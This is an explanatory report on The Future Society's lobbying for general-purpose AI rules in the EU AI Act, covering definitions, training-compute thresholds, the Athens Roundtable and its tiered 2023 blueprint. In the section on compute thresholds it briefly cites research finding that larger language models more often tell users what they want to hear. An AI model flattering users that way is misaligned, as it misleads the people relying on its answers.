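# The Future Society's advocacy on general-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act

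## The Future Society, general-purpose AI and how the AI Act was made

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted it in 2024 after three years of redrafting. Most of the Act concerns AI products in particular settings, such as immigration control or education. One chapter instead puts duties on the companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models that products like OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT run on. The Commission's proposal had no such chapter, and governments, companies, academics and campaigners argued over whether to add one and what it should contain. The Future Society, a small American non-profit with a few people working part-time on EU law, was among the groups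 that supported adding it.

### The organisation and its people

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded The Future Society in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School of Government and was its chief executive until December 2023, according to the Foresight Institute profile *Nicolas Miailhe*. The organisation was incorporated in 2016, according to the Swapcard event listing *The Future Society*. It is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, with its head office in Boston.

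Groups that lobby the EU institutions file an entry in a public Transparency Register and supply the figures themselves. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces the organisation's entry as it stood in September 2024. The Future Society first registered on 11 September 2018, well before the AI Act existed. It declared a yearly budget of just under €2 million and four people working on EU affairs, one at three-quarters time, two at half time and one at a quarter, which is equivalent to two full-time posts.

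It is unclear when The Future Society first had someone in Brussels. ITIF's undated profile, *Nicholas Moës*, describes Moës as The Future Society's representative there, but the register entry gives the Boston address even for the EU office, and no public document found so far confirms a 2021 start. The closest evidence is in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, the policy blueprint at the centre of the organisation's work on general-purpose AI. It wrote there in September 2023 that it had been researching the subject for two years, so since about autumn 2021.

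The blueprint's landing page credits Nicolas (or Nick) Moës and Yohann Ralle. Moës is an economist who came from Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels. While lawmakers were still drafting the Act, he was Director for European AI Governance, his title in the OECD.AI profile *Nicolas Moës*. He later became Executive Director, and until 2024 he also represented Belgium on the international and European committees that write technical standards for AI, according to Foresight Institute's profile, *Nick Moës*. Neither profile dates the promotion, but Miailhe's departure at the end of 2023 suggests it happened around then. Ralle, previously France's deputy national coordinator for AI, now holds the European post, according to his OECD.AI profile, *Yohann Ralle*.

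Frank Ryan is an Associate at the organisation. He worked for several years as a data scientist at start-ups and has master's degrees in technology policy from MIT and in computer science and philosophy from Durham, according to a third OECD.AI profile, *Frank Ryan*. The profile does not include his start date at the organisation.

### Why a model without a purpose did not fit

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe four levels: a few banned uses, high-risk uses that carry most of the obligations, limited-risk uses with some transparency duties, and all other uses, which carry no obligations. Classifying a product this way requires knowing its "intended purpose", a concept the Commission took from EU product safety law. This works for a medical scanner, because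 its manufacturer can specify what it does and who should operate it.

The approach also suited much of the AI that worried people at the time. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces it to the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which drew on earlier debates. Those debates were largely about statistical scoring tools. The best-known was COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate from half a dozen facts about a defendant whether that person would reoffend. Such tools have a single purpose, but GPT-3, then among the best language models, had no particular purpose, and OpenAI released it in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Boine and Rolnick attribute the mismatch to path dependence, since the Commission had chosen its framework in 2020 and kept it.

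Suppose a developer sells access to a language model as an all-round text tool, with no specific use in mind. A software firm buys access and builds a product that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The proposal listed recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm would have to identify, evaluate and reduce the product's risks. But the model might rank applicants with foreign names lower because of a pattern in its training text. The firm did not choose that text, has probably never seen it, and cannot retrain the model. The developer could choose and examine the text and retrain the model, but the proposal gave it no clear duty to do so, because the model had no intended purpose and therefore no high-risk one.

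That arrangement can be defended, since the hiring tool is still regulated, its maker can negotiate for information by contract, and a model that nobody has used has not yet harmed any applicants. But the same model may be built into hundreds of products, and each product's maker would have to discover the same flaw without being able to fix it. Some harms also involve no high-risk product. Gstrein and colleagues mention the use of such models to write phishing messages or ransomware code, and nobody sells a system with that as its declared purpose. Faroldi similarly argued in 2021 that the proposal could not deal with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, because the provisions depended on an intended purpose.

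ChatGPT turned an academic objection into a political one. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. But at least some of the work on the rules was under way before the public took any interest. The Council's position dates from December 2022, within weeks of the release, and its definition of AI already mentions generative systems. Diplomats do not settle a text among all the member states that quickly. Boine and Rolnick therefore simplify a little when they write that policymakers noticed the gap only after the release and added rules late, to a text whose structure had no room for them.

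### Models and the products built on them

By 2023 several terms were in circulation, and The Future Society complained in its blueprint that most definitions ran them together.

The adopted Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model*, which Article 3(63) defines as a model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, gives a marker for this generality. The model should have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and be trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, which means learning from raw material without human labels. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, a model that handles only text, or only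 images, can still qualify if that medium is flexible enough.

*Foundation model* is an older term from computer science for broadly the same thing. Gstrein and colleagues explain it by contrast with earlier machine learning, in which every new task needed its own labelled dataset and model. Those models could be unreliable even within their task. One that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. Developers train a foundation model once, on an enormous body of data, and then adapt it to different tasks. The Parliament used the term in its June 2023 position, alongside a separate definition of general-purpose AI systems. The negotiators dropped "foundation model" from the final text, so it has no legal meaning in the Act.

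A *generative AI system* is a product that people use to produce text, images, audio or video. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one, and it runs on a general-purpose AI model. Such a model can also be part of a product that is hardly generative, such as the hiring tool above, which gives its user a ranked list.

The Future Society wanted to separate models from generative systems to keep obligations proportionate, so that a company with a modest product would not carry those meant for the developer of the model behind it. The adopted Act also separates models from systems. Under the Commission's reading, the rules on AI systems depend on the context of use, while the rules on general-purpose models apply to the model however it is used. Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* points out that the general-purpose rules are the only provisions in the Act that refer to models. In the hiring case, the firm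 now has obligations for its tool, and the developer has obligations for the model, including a duty to give the firm technical documentation.

### Training compute

Anyone who wants stricter rules for the most capable models needs a way of telling which ones those are. The Future Society proposed training compute as a stand-in for capability, and the Act relies on it too. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

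training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

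OpenAI reported that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of its training compute, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The adopted Act sets its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times higher, so GPT-3, the model that best illustrates the gap in the 2021 proposal, would fall well short of the final law's strictest tier. Training a model at that threshold costs tens of millions of euros, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the Commission cites.

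Compute is a large part of the cost of training, so developers budget for it in advance and know the figure without testing anything. A regulator can therefore ask for notice before training has finished. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. The Commission accepts that models below the compute threshold may pose large-scale risks, for instance because very many people use them or because someone has connected them to other software. The Future Society proposed compute as an approximation to use until better metrics were available.

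### Who holds the pen

An outside group has no vote at any stage of making an EU law. It can only try to persuade whoever is drafting the text, and the AI Act's drafters changed repeatedly.

| Stage | Date | Who holds the pen |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | Commission officials |
| Council position | December 2022 | Ministers and diplomats of the member states |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | Members of the European Parliament |
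| Trilogue | June to 8 December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament, Council and Commission, in closed meetings |
| Adoption | 13 March 2024 (Parliament), 21 May 2024 (Council) | Nobody, in practice: both bodies vote on a finished text |
| Code of practice | 2024 to July 2025 | Independent chairs and vice-chairs, whom the Commission's AI Office convenes |
| Enforcement | From 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, which supervises model providers |

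The process is more open to outsiders while the Council and the Parliament are writing their positions, because there are many people to approach and a draft to propose changes to. During the trilogue, outsiders have few people to approach and often work from leaked drafts. The talks on the AI Act ended in a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues, with general-purpose AI among the most disputed points.

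After that, the member states and the Parliament could only approve or reject the text. In a statement of 30 January, *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), The Future Society urged them to approve it, arguing that a replacement law would take at least two more years. The Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

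Drafting then continued with the code of practice. The Act states the duties of model providers in general terms, and the voluntary code describes in more detail how providers can meet them. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote it in four working groups, taking comments from around 1,000 participants. The legal deadline was 2 May 2025, but the final version came out in July, a few weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

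The AI Office, which the Commission launched on 21 February 2024, handles enforcement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Historic Timeline*. Lawmakers had already amended the Act by the time the Office's enforcement powers over model providers began in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of targeted amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Jones and Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act timeline*.

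## Reaching lawmakers: consultation responses, amendments and meetings

The Future Society offered wording to people drafting amendments and held events for officials, and it may also have answered the Commission's public consultation. These were the three main ways an outside group could put its case on the AI Act between 2021 and mid-2023. Anyone could answer the consultation, so each response competed with many others. Suggested wording had no effect unless a member of the Parliament tabled it or a government took it up in the Council. Events gave their organisers time with officials but rarely left a record of who persuaded whom.

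### The 2021 consultation

The Commission took comments on its proposal until 6 August 2021. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) objected in its response that the draft put business interests and the single market for AI products above people's fundamental rights. The Future Society's criticism that year, set out in a paper called *Trust in Excellence & Excellence in Trust*, was more about institutions and economics. The title plays on the "excellence and trust" promised in the Commission's 2020 White Paper. No public copy of the paper has turned up, and it is unclear whether the organisation submitted it to the consultation. A reader's note, *FutureSociety2021TrustInExcellence*, is still accessible and quotes a passage from each of the paper's three main arguments.

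On enforcement, The Future Society welcomed the Commission's plans for a European AI Board and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It added that such a fast-moving field would need "a strong & effective governance capacity".

It also criticised the concept of intended purpose because it "inherently constrains governance mostly to the immediate micro-level interactions" between a system and its surroundings. For example, a regulator who starts from the purpose of the hiring tool in the previous section can ask whether it treats one firm's applicants fairly. But the regulator has no obvious reason to ask what happens when most employers in a country rank candidates with the same underlying model.

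The economic argument was that AI could become a "market for lemons", a term economists take from the slang for a bad used car. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the average quality falls. The Future Society feared the same for AI because customers usually cannot see how carefully a supplier built the product, so careful suppliers cannot charge for their care. It proposed more transparency and a law that would "keep the regulatory burden onto those with the most information available".

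None of the quoted passages mentions general-purpose AI, but the economic argument leads fairly directly to The Future Society's later position, because a language model's developer knows the most about it. The passages also contain no legal wording, so an official who agreed with all three arguments would still have had to work out which article to change and how. According to the note, the paper also assumed a great deal of background, including "multiple years of discussion". That would have been a bigger obstacle for a newly arrived parliamentary assistant than for the Commission officials who wrote the proposal.

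### A definition of general-purpose AI

The Future Society had draft wording by the following spring. Nicolas Moës's briefing *Defining General-purpose AI systems in the AI Act* is dated 13 April 2022. Its file name begins with a 3, so there were probably companion papers. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) reproduces the two definitions he proposed. Uuk and Gutierrez worked at the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that lobbied on the Act, and had helped to write a competing definition. Drafters at this stage wrote about general-purpose AI *systems*, and the separate legal category of models came later.

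Moës labelled one definition "preferred" and the other "OK/temporary". Under the preferred definition, a system would be general-purpose if it scored "above x%", with x left open, on a standardised EU "testing suite for generality" run by a "European Benchmarking Institute". The temporary definition covered systems that, without substantial modification, "can be reasonably foreseen to carry out a broad range of tasks" from an official EU list. He suggested ten tasks as a possible minimum.

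The Commission's proposal contained no definition of general-purpose AI to amend. It dealt with the subject only indirectly, through Article 28(1), on when another company takes over a provider's obligations. According to a briefing by Mozilla (2022), the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, a company that adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose, or fine-tuned it (trained it further on its own data), would carry all the provider's responsibilities. The Council wrote the first official definition below, which began as a proposal by the French presidency in 2022.

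| Text | Date | What makes AI general-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | No definition; whoever adapts the system takes on the provider's duties |
| Moës, preferred | 13 April 2022 | A score above a set percentage on an official EU test of generality |
| Moës, temporary | 13 April 2022 | A foreseeable ability to do many of the tasks on an official EU list, perhaps ten or more |
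| Council position | December 2022 | The provider's intention that the system perform widely useful functions, such as translation, speech recognition or pattern detection |
| Adopted Act | 2024 | The model's "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently |

Moës and the Council differ most over intention. The Council's text counted a system as general-purpose if its provider *intended* it to perform such functions. Moës's temporary wording depended on what the system could foreseeably do, whatever its provider intended. The difference matters in a case that Uuk and colleagues describe. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a text-based video game, customised GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right prompts gave them access to the rest of GPT-3's abilities. The game would probably not count as general-purpose AI under the Council's wording,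 because its makers intended it for one thing. It probably would under Moës's, since anyone who puts an open text box in front of GPT-3 can foresee that people will type other requests into it.

The Council's definition was also very broad. Uuk and colleagues warn that it might cover even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, presumably because fitting a line is a way of detecting a pattern. They cite a survey of European start-ups in which 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the Council's draft and another 13% were unsure. On those answers, a rule meant for the few companies that build large models would have applied to nearly half of the start-ups surveyed. Moës's task count would exclude most such products. A translation program performs one widely useful function, which is enough to meet the Council's definition, but it would fall far short of ten tasks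 on any sensible list.

A threshold based on how many tasks a system can perform requires a list of tasks, and the EU did not have one. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the existing candidates. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, contains about 19,500 task statements and a shorter list of 300 broader work activities, an average of 65 statements per activity. It counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, for example. A system that could perform only one broad activity might therefore pass a ten-task threshold on the long list and fail it on the short one. BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tests for language models, includes finding the legal moves in a chess position and working out logical expressions, but a very versatile image model would score badly because the tests are for language.

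Uuk and colleagues add that any such list would need updating as new products created new tasks, and that a numerical threshold gives developers a reason to stay just under it. For example, a developer facing a limit of ten tasks could market a system with nine. Counting tasks also ignores how well a system performs them. A crude autocomplete program can in theory finish a complex report, but the result would be very poor.

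Moës's preferred definition deals with that last problem because it relies on test scores. Uuk and colleagues discuss his proposal only as a way of counting tasks, which understates its merits a little. But to use the preferred version in the Act, lawmakers would also have had to found the institute, commission the tests and agree on x while the technology was still changing. Moës's label for the simpler version suggests that he recognised this difficulty.

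The adopted definition includes some of what he wanted. *Recital 100*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu that reproduces the Act's wording, shows that the test is now what a model "displays" and "is capable of", no longer what the provider intended. The word "competently" makes the test cover how well a model performs tasks as well as how many it can perform. The Act has no official list, minimum score or benchmarking institute, and it leaves "significant generality" open to interpretation. It also keeps parts of the Council's draft, including the ideas that it makes no difference how a provider puts the product on the market and that others can build it into their own products.

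Others also proposed wording, some of it closer to the official texts than Moës's. In 2022, Gutierrez, Uuk and three co-authors proposed covering systems that can do "a range of distinct tasks", including some for which nobody had "intentionally and specifically trained" them. The adopted Act also refers to a range of "distinct tasks". *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes another definition, apparently the Parliament's from June 2023, based on uses for which a system was not "intentionally and specifically designed", which differs from the Gutierrez phrase by one word. Neither text matches Moës's phrases as closely. His briefing could still have helped to shift drafters' focus from intention to capability, but several groups were pushing for that change at the same time.

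It is also unclear to whom he addressed the briefing and whether anyone tabled it. The briefing was well timed for the Parliament, whose two lead committees, on the internal market and on civil liberties, published their members' amendments in June 2022, two months after the date on the briefing. One document in that set contains amendments 310 to 538. Each amendment carries a member's name, but members do not have to credit whoever supplied the wording.

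Industry groups were meanwhile asking for the opposite. In the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act and High-Risk Obligations* (2022), dated 27 September and issued by BSA, which represents software companies, a group of trade associations objected to extending the Act's high-risk obligations to general-purpose AI. The signatories said they supported the Act's objectives, and quoted the Commission's promise to limit the law to "the minimum necessary requirements". The trade press reported their position as a call to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act. Their case was easier to make against the Council's definition than against Moës's, because the Council's covered nearly half of all start-ups, which does look like more than the minimum. A narrow definition would not have satisfied companies that wanted no such obligations, but they could no longer have used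 the small firms as an argument.

### A body to enforce the rules

The Future Society's 2021 call for governance capacity did not specify what kind of body should have it. The Commission had proposed an AI Board, in which national regulators would coordinate their work. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency*, the Parliament's co-rapporteurs, the two members in charge of the file, proposed in November (most likely of 2022) to replace the Board with an AI Office. The Office would be independent, with its own legal personality, funding and staff. The Alliance, which represents small technology companies, supported the idea despite worries about the budget. It thought such a body could help small innovators and make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

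Whether enforcement is central or national matters more for general-purpose models than for most products. A national regulator can inspect a hiring tool used in its own country. But if a model is used in products across all the member states, more than two dozen national regulators would have to investigate the same developer, each with its own engineers who can understand the model, while a central office would need only one team.

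The Future Society reportedly wrote a paper on this subject, *Giving Agency to the AI Act*, but no public copy has been found, so its date, addressee and exact requests remain unknown. In a January 2024 statement, the organisation praised the adopted arrangement, in which the AI Office is part of the Commission and the AI Board remains alongside it to coordinate implementation. This arrangement provides much less independence than the co-rapporteurs had wanted. The statement also welcomed a panel of independent experts who would develop methods for evaluating the most capable models. The panel loosely resembles Moës's benchmarking institute, although it does not decide which models count as general-purpose.

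### The Athens Roundtable

The Future Society's main way of meeting officials was a conference, the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. It founded the event in 2019, under the patronage of the Greek presidency, with ELONtech, a group of lawyers and technologists who study how law deals with new technology. The conference initially covered a broader subject than the AI Act and focused more on the courts. One result was an online course on AI for judges and others in the legal system, which UNESCO and The Future Society launched in March 2022.

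The European Parliament was involved early through STOA, its panel on the future of science and technology. STOA (2021) reports that it co-hosted the 2020 edition on 16 and 17 November, five months before the Commission proposed the Act. It brought questions about standards and certificates that would let judges, lawyers and citizens know when to trust an AI system. STOA also co-hosted the 2021 edition, held online on 6 and 7 December. The Council of Europe (2021), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, co-hosted too and announced a programme on international AI policy, technical standards and benchmarks.

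The 2022 Roundtable took place at the Parliament's Brussels building on 1 December, with a second day online, according to the European Commission's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2022), an invitation on one of the Commission's websites. The seven co-hosts were the Parliament, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the engineering association IEEE, the law firm Cravath and Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS.

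The programme by The Future Society (2022) lists many of the people then working on the Act. Moës was to moderate a panel on how to make the Act enforceable. The speakers included Werner Stengg, from the office of Commission Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager, MEPs Eva Kaili and Eva Maydell, and a Slovak deputy minister. They were to discuss the amendments and compromises that had emerged so far and the Act's red lines. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two co-rapporteurs, gave closing remarks in a recorded video, so participants could not question him.

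General-purpose AI was on the agenda of a different panel, "Future-Proofing AI Governance", which The Future Society organised and Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute moderated. The listed speakers were Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry; Marek Havrda, a deputy minister from the Czech Republic, which then held the Council presidency; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic; and Sasha Rubel of Amazon Web Services. Two questions in the programme bore directly on the dispute over the Act: how laws such as the AI Act should "address general purpose AI systems", and how to divide responsibility along the value chain, the line of companies from a model's developer to the final user.

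The file name of this version of the programme is dated 26 November 2022, so the organisers had scheduled a discussion of general-purpose AI between the Commission, the Council presidency and two large companies at least four days before the release of ChatGPT. The panel took place only five days before the Council adopted its position on 6 December, which left little time to influence it. The Parliament was still half a year from voting on its position, which would place duties directly on developers of foundation models in Article 28b.

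On the second day, a panel on measuring AI returned to the kind of testing that Moës had wanted to write into the Act. The panellists included Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, the European standards bodies' joint committee on AI, and Elham Tabassi of the American standards institute NIST. The Roundtable also ran what its organisers called an ongoing programme for "interoperable AI benchmarks". The Future Society was still bringing together people who could have built tests while drafters in the Council were settling on a definition that didn't include any.

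A programme shows who was due to speak, but no written account of the panellists' answers on general-purpose AI has come to light. The main publication connected with the event was a manifesto, *Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. John Cabot University's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* names Paul Nemitz, Konstantinos Karachalios and Nicolas Economou as founders of the group behind it. Nemitz was a principal adviser in the Commission's justice department, and Economou chaired The Future Society's initiative on law and society. The group planned to present the manifesto at the Parliament that December, and the Roundtable's programme gave it a session with Nemitz and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner at the FTC, the American consumer protection agency. An official and a lobbyist publishing a text together suggests a closer working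 relationship than a consultation response could create. But the question for the manifesto session was about enforcing AI law in general and did not specifically address general-purpose models.

The Roundtable reached far more senior people than Moës's briefing but left much less to examine. Readers can compare his two definitions with the adopted Act to see which parts it includes, but they cannot do the same with conversations after a panel, even though those may well have mattered more. The companies had the same opportunity to talk, and Amazon, which had a commercial interest in where the Act would place the duties, was also a co-host. Any private meetings between The Future Society and the officials on its panels would appear, if anywhere, in the registers where EU officials and members of the Parliament declare their contacts with lobbyists.

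In 2023 the Roundtable moved away from Brussels and focused more closely on general-purpose AI. It was held online and in Washington on 30 November and 1 December, according to IEEE-USA's *The Athens Roundtable* (2023). Its announced theme was foundation models and generative AI, according to the Athens Roundtable's *The premier international, multi-stakeholder forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). EU negotiators reached their deal on the same subject a week later, on 8 December.

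By the London edition in December 2025, the Act's duties on model providers already applied. In a closed session at that meeting, 76 experts discussed red lines for AI, meaning limits that no developer or user should cross. According to The Future Society's published summary, they wanted technical thresholds that authorities could enforce, ways to verify compliance, and multilateral standards based on existing international law. The Act's own bans mostly concern practices, such as social scoring or subliminal manipulation. A technical threshold would work more like the Act's compute limit for general-purpose models, which applies before anyone has misused the model. The summary does not propose a change to the Act or name an EU official among the participants.

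## Sorting models into tiers: the September 2023 blueprint

Article 28b, which the Parliament adopted in June 2023, put the same core duties on all foundation model providers. A university group releasing a small model under an open-source licence would have had to assess the model's risks, document it and run a quality management system, much as OpenAI would for GPT-4. On 27 September 2023, during the trilogue, The Future Society published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, which proposed stricter duties for the models likely to pose the most risk. No copy of the full blueprint or its executive summary has been found, so four of its seven challenges, its compute thresholds, its lists of requirements and the details of its extra measures remain unknown.

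### Separate tiers for models and products

In its published summary, The Future Society counted seven challenges that arise mostly with general-purpose and generative AI, and named three: generalisation, concentration of power and misuse. Generalisation presumably means a model can do things nobody trained it to do, so its developer cannot test every use in advance. Power becomes concentrated if only a few companies can afford to build the models that everyone else's products depend on. Misuse would include the phishing messages and ransomware mentioned earlier.

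A company that builds a product on someone else's model can block some kinds of misuse, but it cannot change how the model generalises and has no power over the market. The separate tier for generative systems spares such companies duties they could not carry out.

Few others made this separation at the time. That July, the Future of Life Institute (2023) had suggested that the Act cover foundation models and generative AI with a single definition. Article 28b did distinguish the two, but it gave extra duties, such as safeguards against illegal content, to companies that turned a foundation model into a generative AI system, while the blueprint gave makers of generative systems the fewest duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the blueprint's criticism of muddled definitions to Moës and Frank Ryan's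 review of 28 academic and policy definitions. (One of the paper's five authors works at The Future Society.)

| Tier | What it covers | Providers, September 2023 | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | Products that generate content, usually built on a general-purpose AI model | More than 400 | The smallest set |
| Type-I models | General-purpose AI models short of the cutting edge | About 14 | A larger set, but not all |
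| Type-II models | Cutting-edge general-purpose AI models | About 10 | The full set |

Six companies supplied both types of model, so the upper two tiers covered only about 18 companies between them. The adopted Act also has two levels of duties for model providers. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents.

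The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo published just before the last trilogue, is the best clue to where the organisation wanted the line for the strictest tier. The thresholds under discussion then ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The memo recommended stricter binding requirements for models of 10^24 FLOP and called some competing proposals "unreasonably high thresholds". But it counted only six companies with models above 10^24, whereas the blueprint had about ten Type-II providers. The difference may be partly because the memo left out public bodies, or the blueprint's line may have been somewhat lower.

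In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a note for a research group on catastrophic risks, Bas estimated that lowering the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 would add about twenty models, including BLOOM, an open-source language model whose developers, he thought, probably could not afford to meet the strictest duties.

The Future Society also proposed measures on enforcement, open-source models, combinations of models and the value chain, and the need for each is fairly clear. A regulator has to be able to check the compute figure that a company reports. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, other people can remove its safety training and the developer cannot recall it. A company could combine several Type-I models into a product that does as much as a Type-II model, although none of them meets the Type-II threshold. And if one company trains a model and another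 retrains it, the law has to specify each company's duties.

### From generality to compute

The Future Society sorted models by the generality of their capabilities, which in its view "predicts quite well how risky the GPAI model is". Generality is hard to measure, and the case for using training compute instead has four steps:

1. The more general a model's capabilities, the more risk it poses.
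2. Models trained with more compute tend to have more general capabilities.
3. A developer knows a model's training compute in advance and cannot easily misjudge it.
4. The law can therefore use training compute to sort models until someone develops a better measure.

There are good reasons to expect a more general model to be riskier. People can misuse it in more ways, and its developer will have tested a smaller share of what it can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also points out that many capabilities are dual-use, giving the example of automated hacking, which can help attackers as well as defenders. In its December memo, The Future Society added that more capable models are harder to predict and keep safe. It cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which found that larger models more often told users what they wanted to hear. That finding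 supports the claim only loosely, because it concerns a few behaviours and compares models by size rather than generality.

Some narrow models are dangerous too. Bas mentions systems for discovering drugs and finding software vulnerabilities. The American executive order of October 2023 dealt with part of this problem by setting a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. These tools are outside the scope of the blueprint, which was only about general-purpose AI, but Bas warns that some of them might not fall under the Act's high-risk categories either.

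Image generators are a harder case, because they can qualify as general-purpose AI models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, listed child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the harms that people had already caused with such models. Training an image generator can take fairly little compute. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an early open one, reported about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips. Multiplying the training time by the chip's top speed, and by the share of that speed a developer achieves in practice, gives an estimate in FLOP. Bas puts that share at 30% to 40%:

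150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.35 ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and well below 10^24. A threshold of 10^24 would therefore have kept Stable Diffusion out of the strictest tier, though the duties of a lower tier would probably still have applied.

The link between compute and generality is statistical. Bas cites research in which models trained with more compute did better on benchmarks overall, but their performance on some tasks was barely related to compute and on a few tasks got worse. The relationship also changes over time as algorithms improve. Bas cites estimates that these improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. At those rates, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in September 2023 would take between 7 × 10^22 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP three years later.

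*Beyond FLOPs*, by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes some of the techniques that contribute to these savings. Cravath co-hosted the 2022 Athens Roundtable. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which lowers its compute. Google DeepMind's Griffin performed about as well as conventional models while training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on another model's output, to give it strong abilities for a fraction of the compute.

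The Future Society planned to update the compute threshold over time, but it isn't clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. It should fall as algorithms improve if Type-II means any model above a fixed level of danger. But if Type-II means the cutting edge, as The Future Society's own label suggests, the threshold should rise as the leading developers train larger models. Another reason to raise it, according to Bas, is that authorities gradually learn to manage the risks of older models. However, raising it would free some models from the strictest duties even though they would be no less capable than before.

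Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, weaken the link further. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. An answer with 10,000 tokens of working takes roughly a hundred times as much computing as one of 100 tokens, and none of this counts as training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and reported results comparable to o1's. It had built R1 on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb from the first section, training that base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the Act's threshold. The additional training that turned it into R1 took comparatively little.

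R1 is a problem for a threshold of 10^25 but not for the 10^24 threshold that The Future Society recommended in December 2023. Bas argued for a low threshold for this kind of reason. A finished model can become more capable through better prompts, new tools or scaffolds, which are programs that guide it through a task in steps, so a model that looks harmless when training ends may not stay that way. The drawback of a low threshold is that it covers more small developers.

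The argument is strongest in its claim that developers know their training compute, since they have to budget for it. By The Future Society's estimates, chips and other hardware made up about a third of the investment in a 10^24 FLOP model and about four-fifths in a 10^25 FLOP model. Small errors also matter little unless a model is close to the threshold between tiers. In the Stable Diffusion example, replacing 35% with 30% or 40% gives 5 × 10^22 or 7 × 10^22 FLOP, and a tier can easily span a factor of ten.

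Regulators would have a harder time checking the figure. Bas suggests that auditors could compare a company's budget and hardware logs with the size of its model and dataset. He adds that surprisingly good results from little compute might indicate a false report. After a few years of efficiency gains, though, such results might just as well reflect the developer's skill.

*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the model developer Cohere, asks policymakers to define more clearly how to calculate FLOP. For example, if a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, it may be unclear whether to count only the small model's training or the large one's as well. New York's RAISE Act avoids this problem by covering models distilled from those already above its threshold, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. They also worry that some developers will stop training just short of a threshold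 to avoid regulation, and so release models with more errors and biases than necessary.

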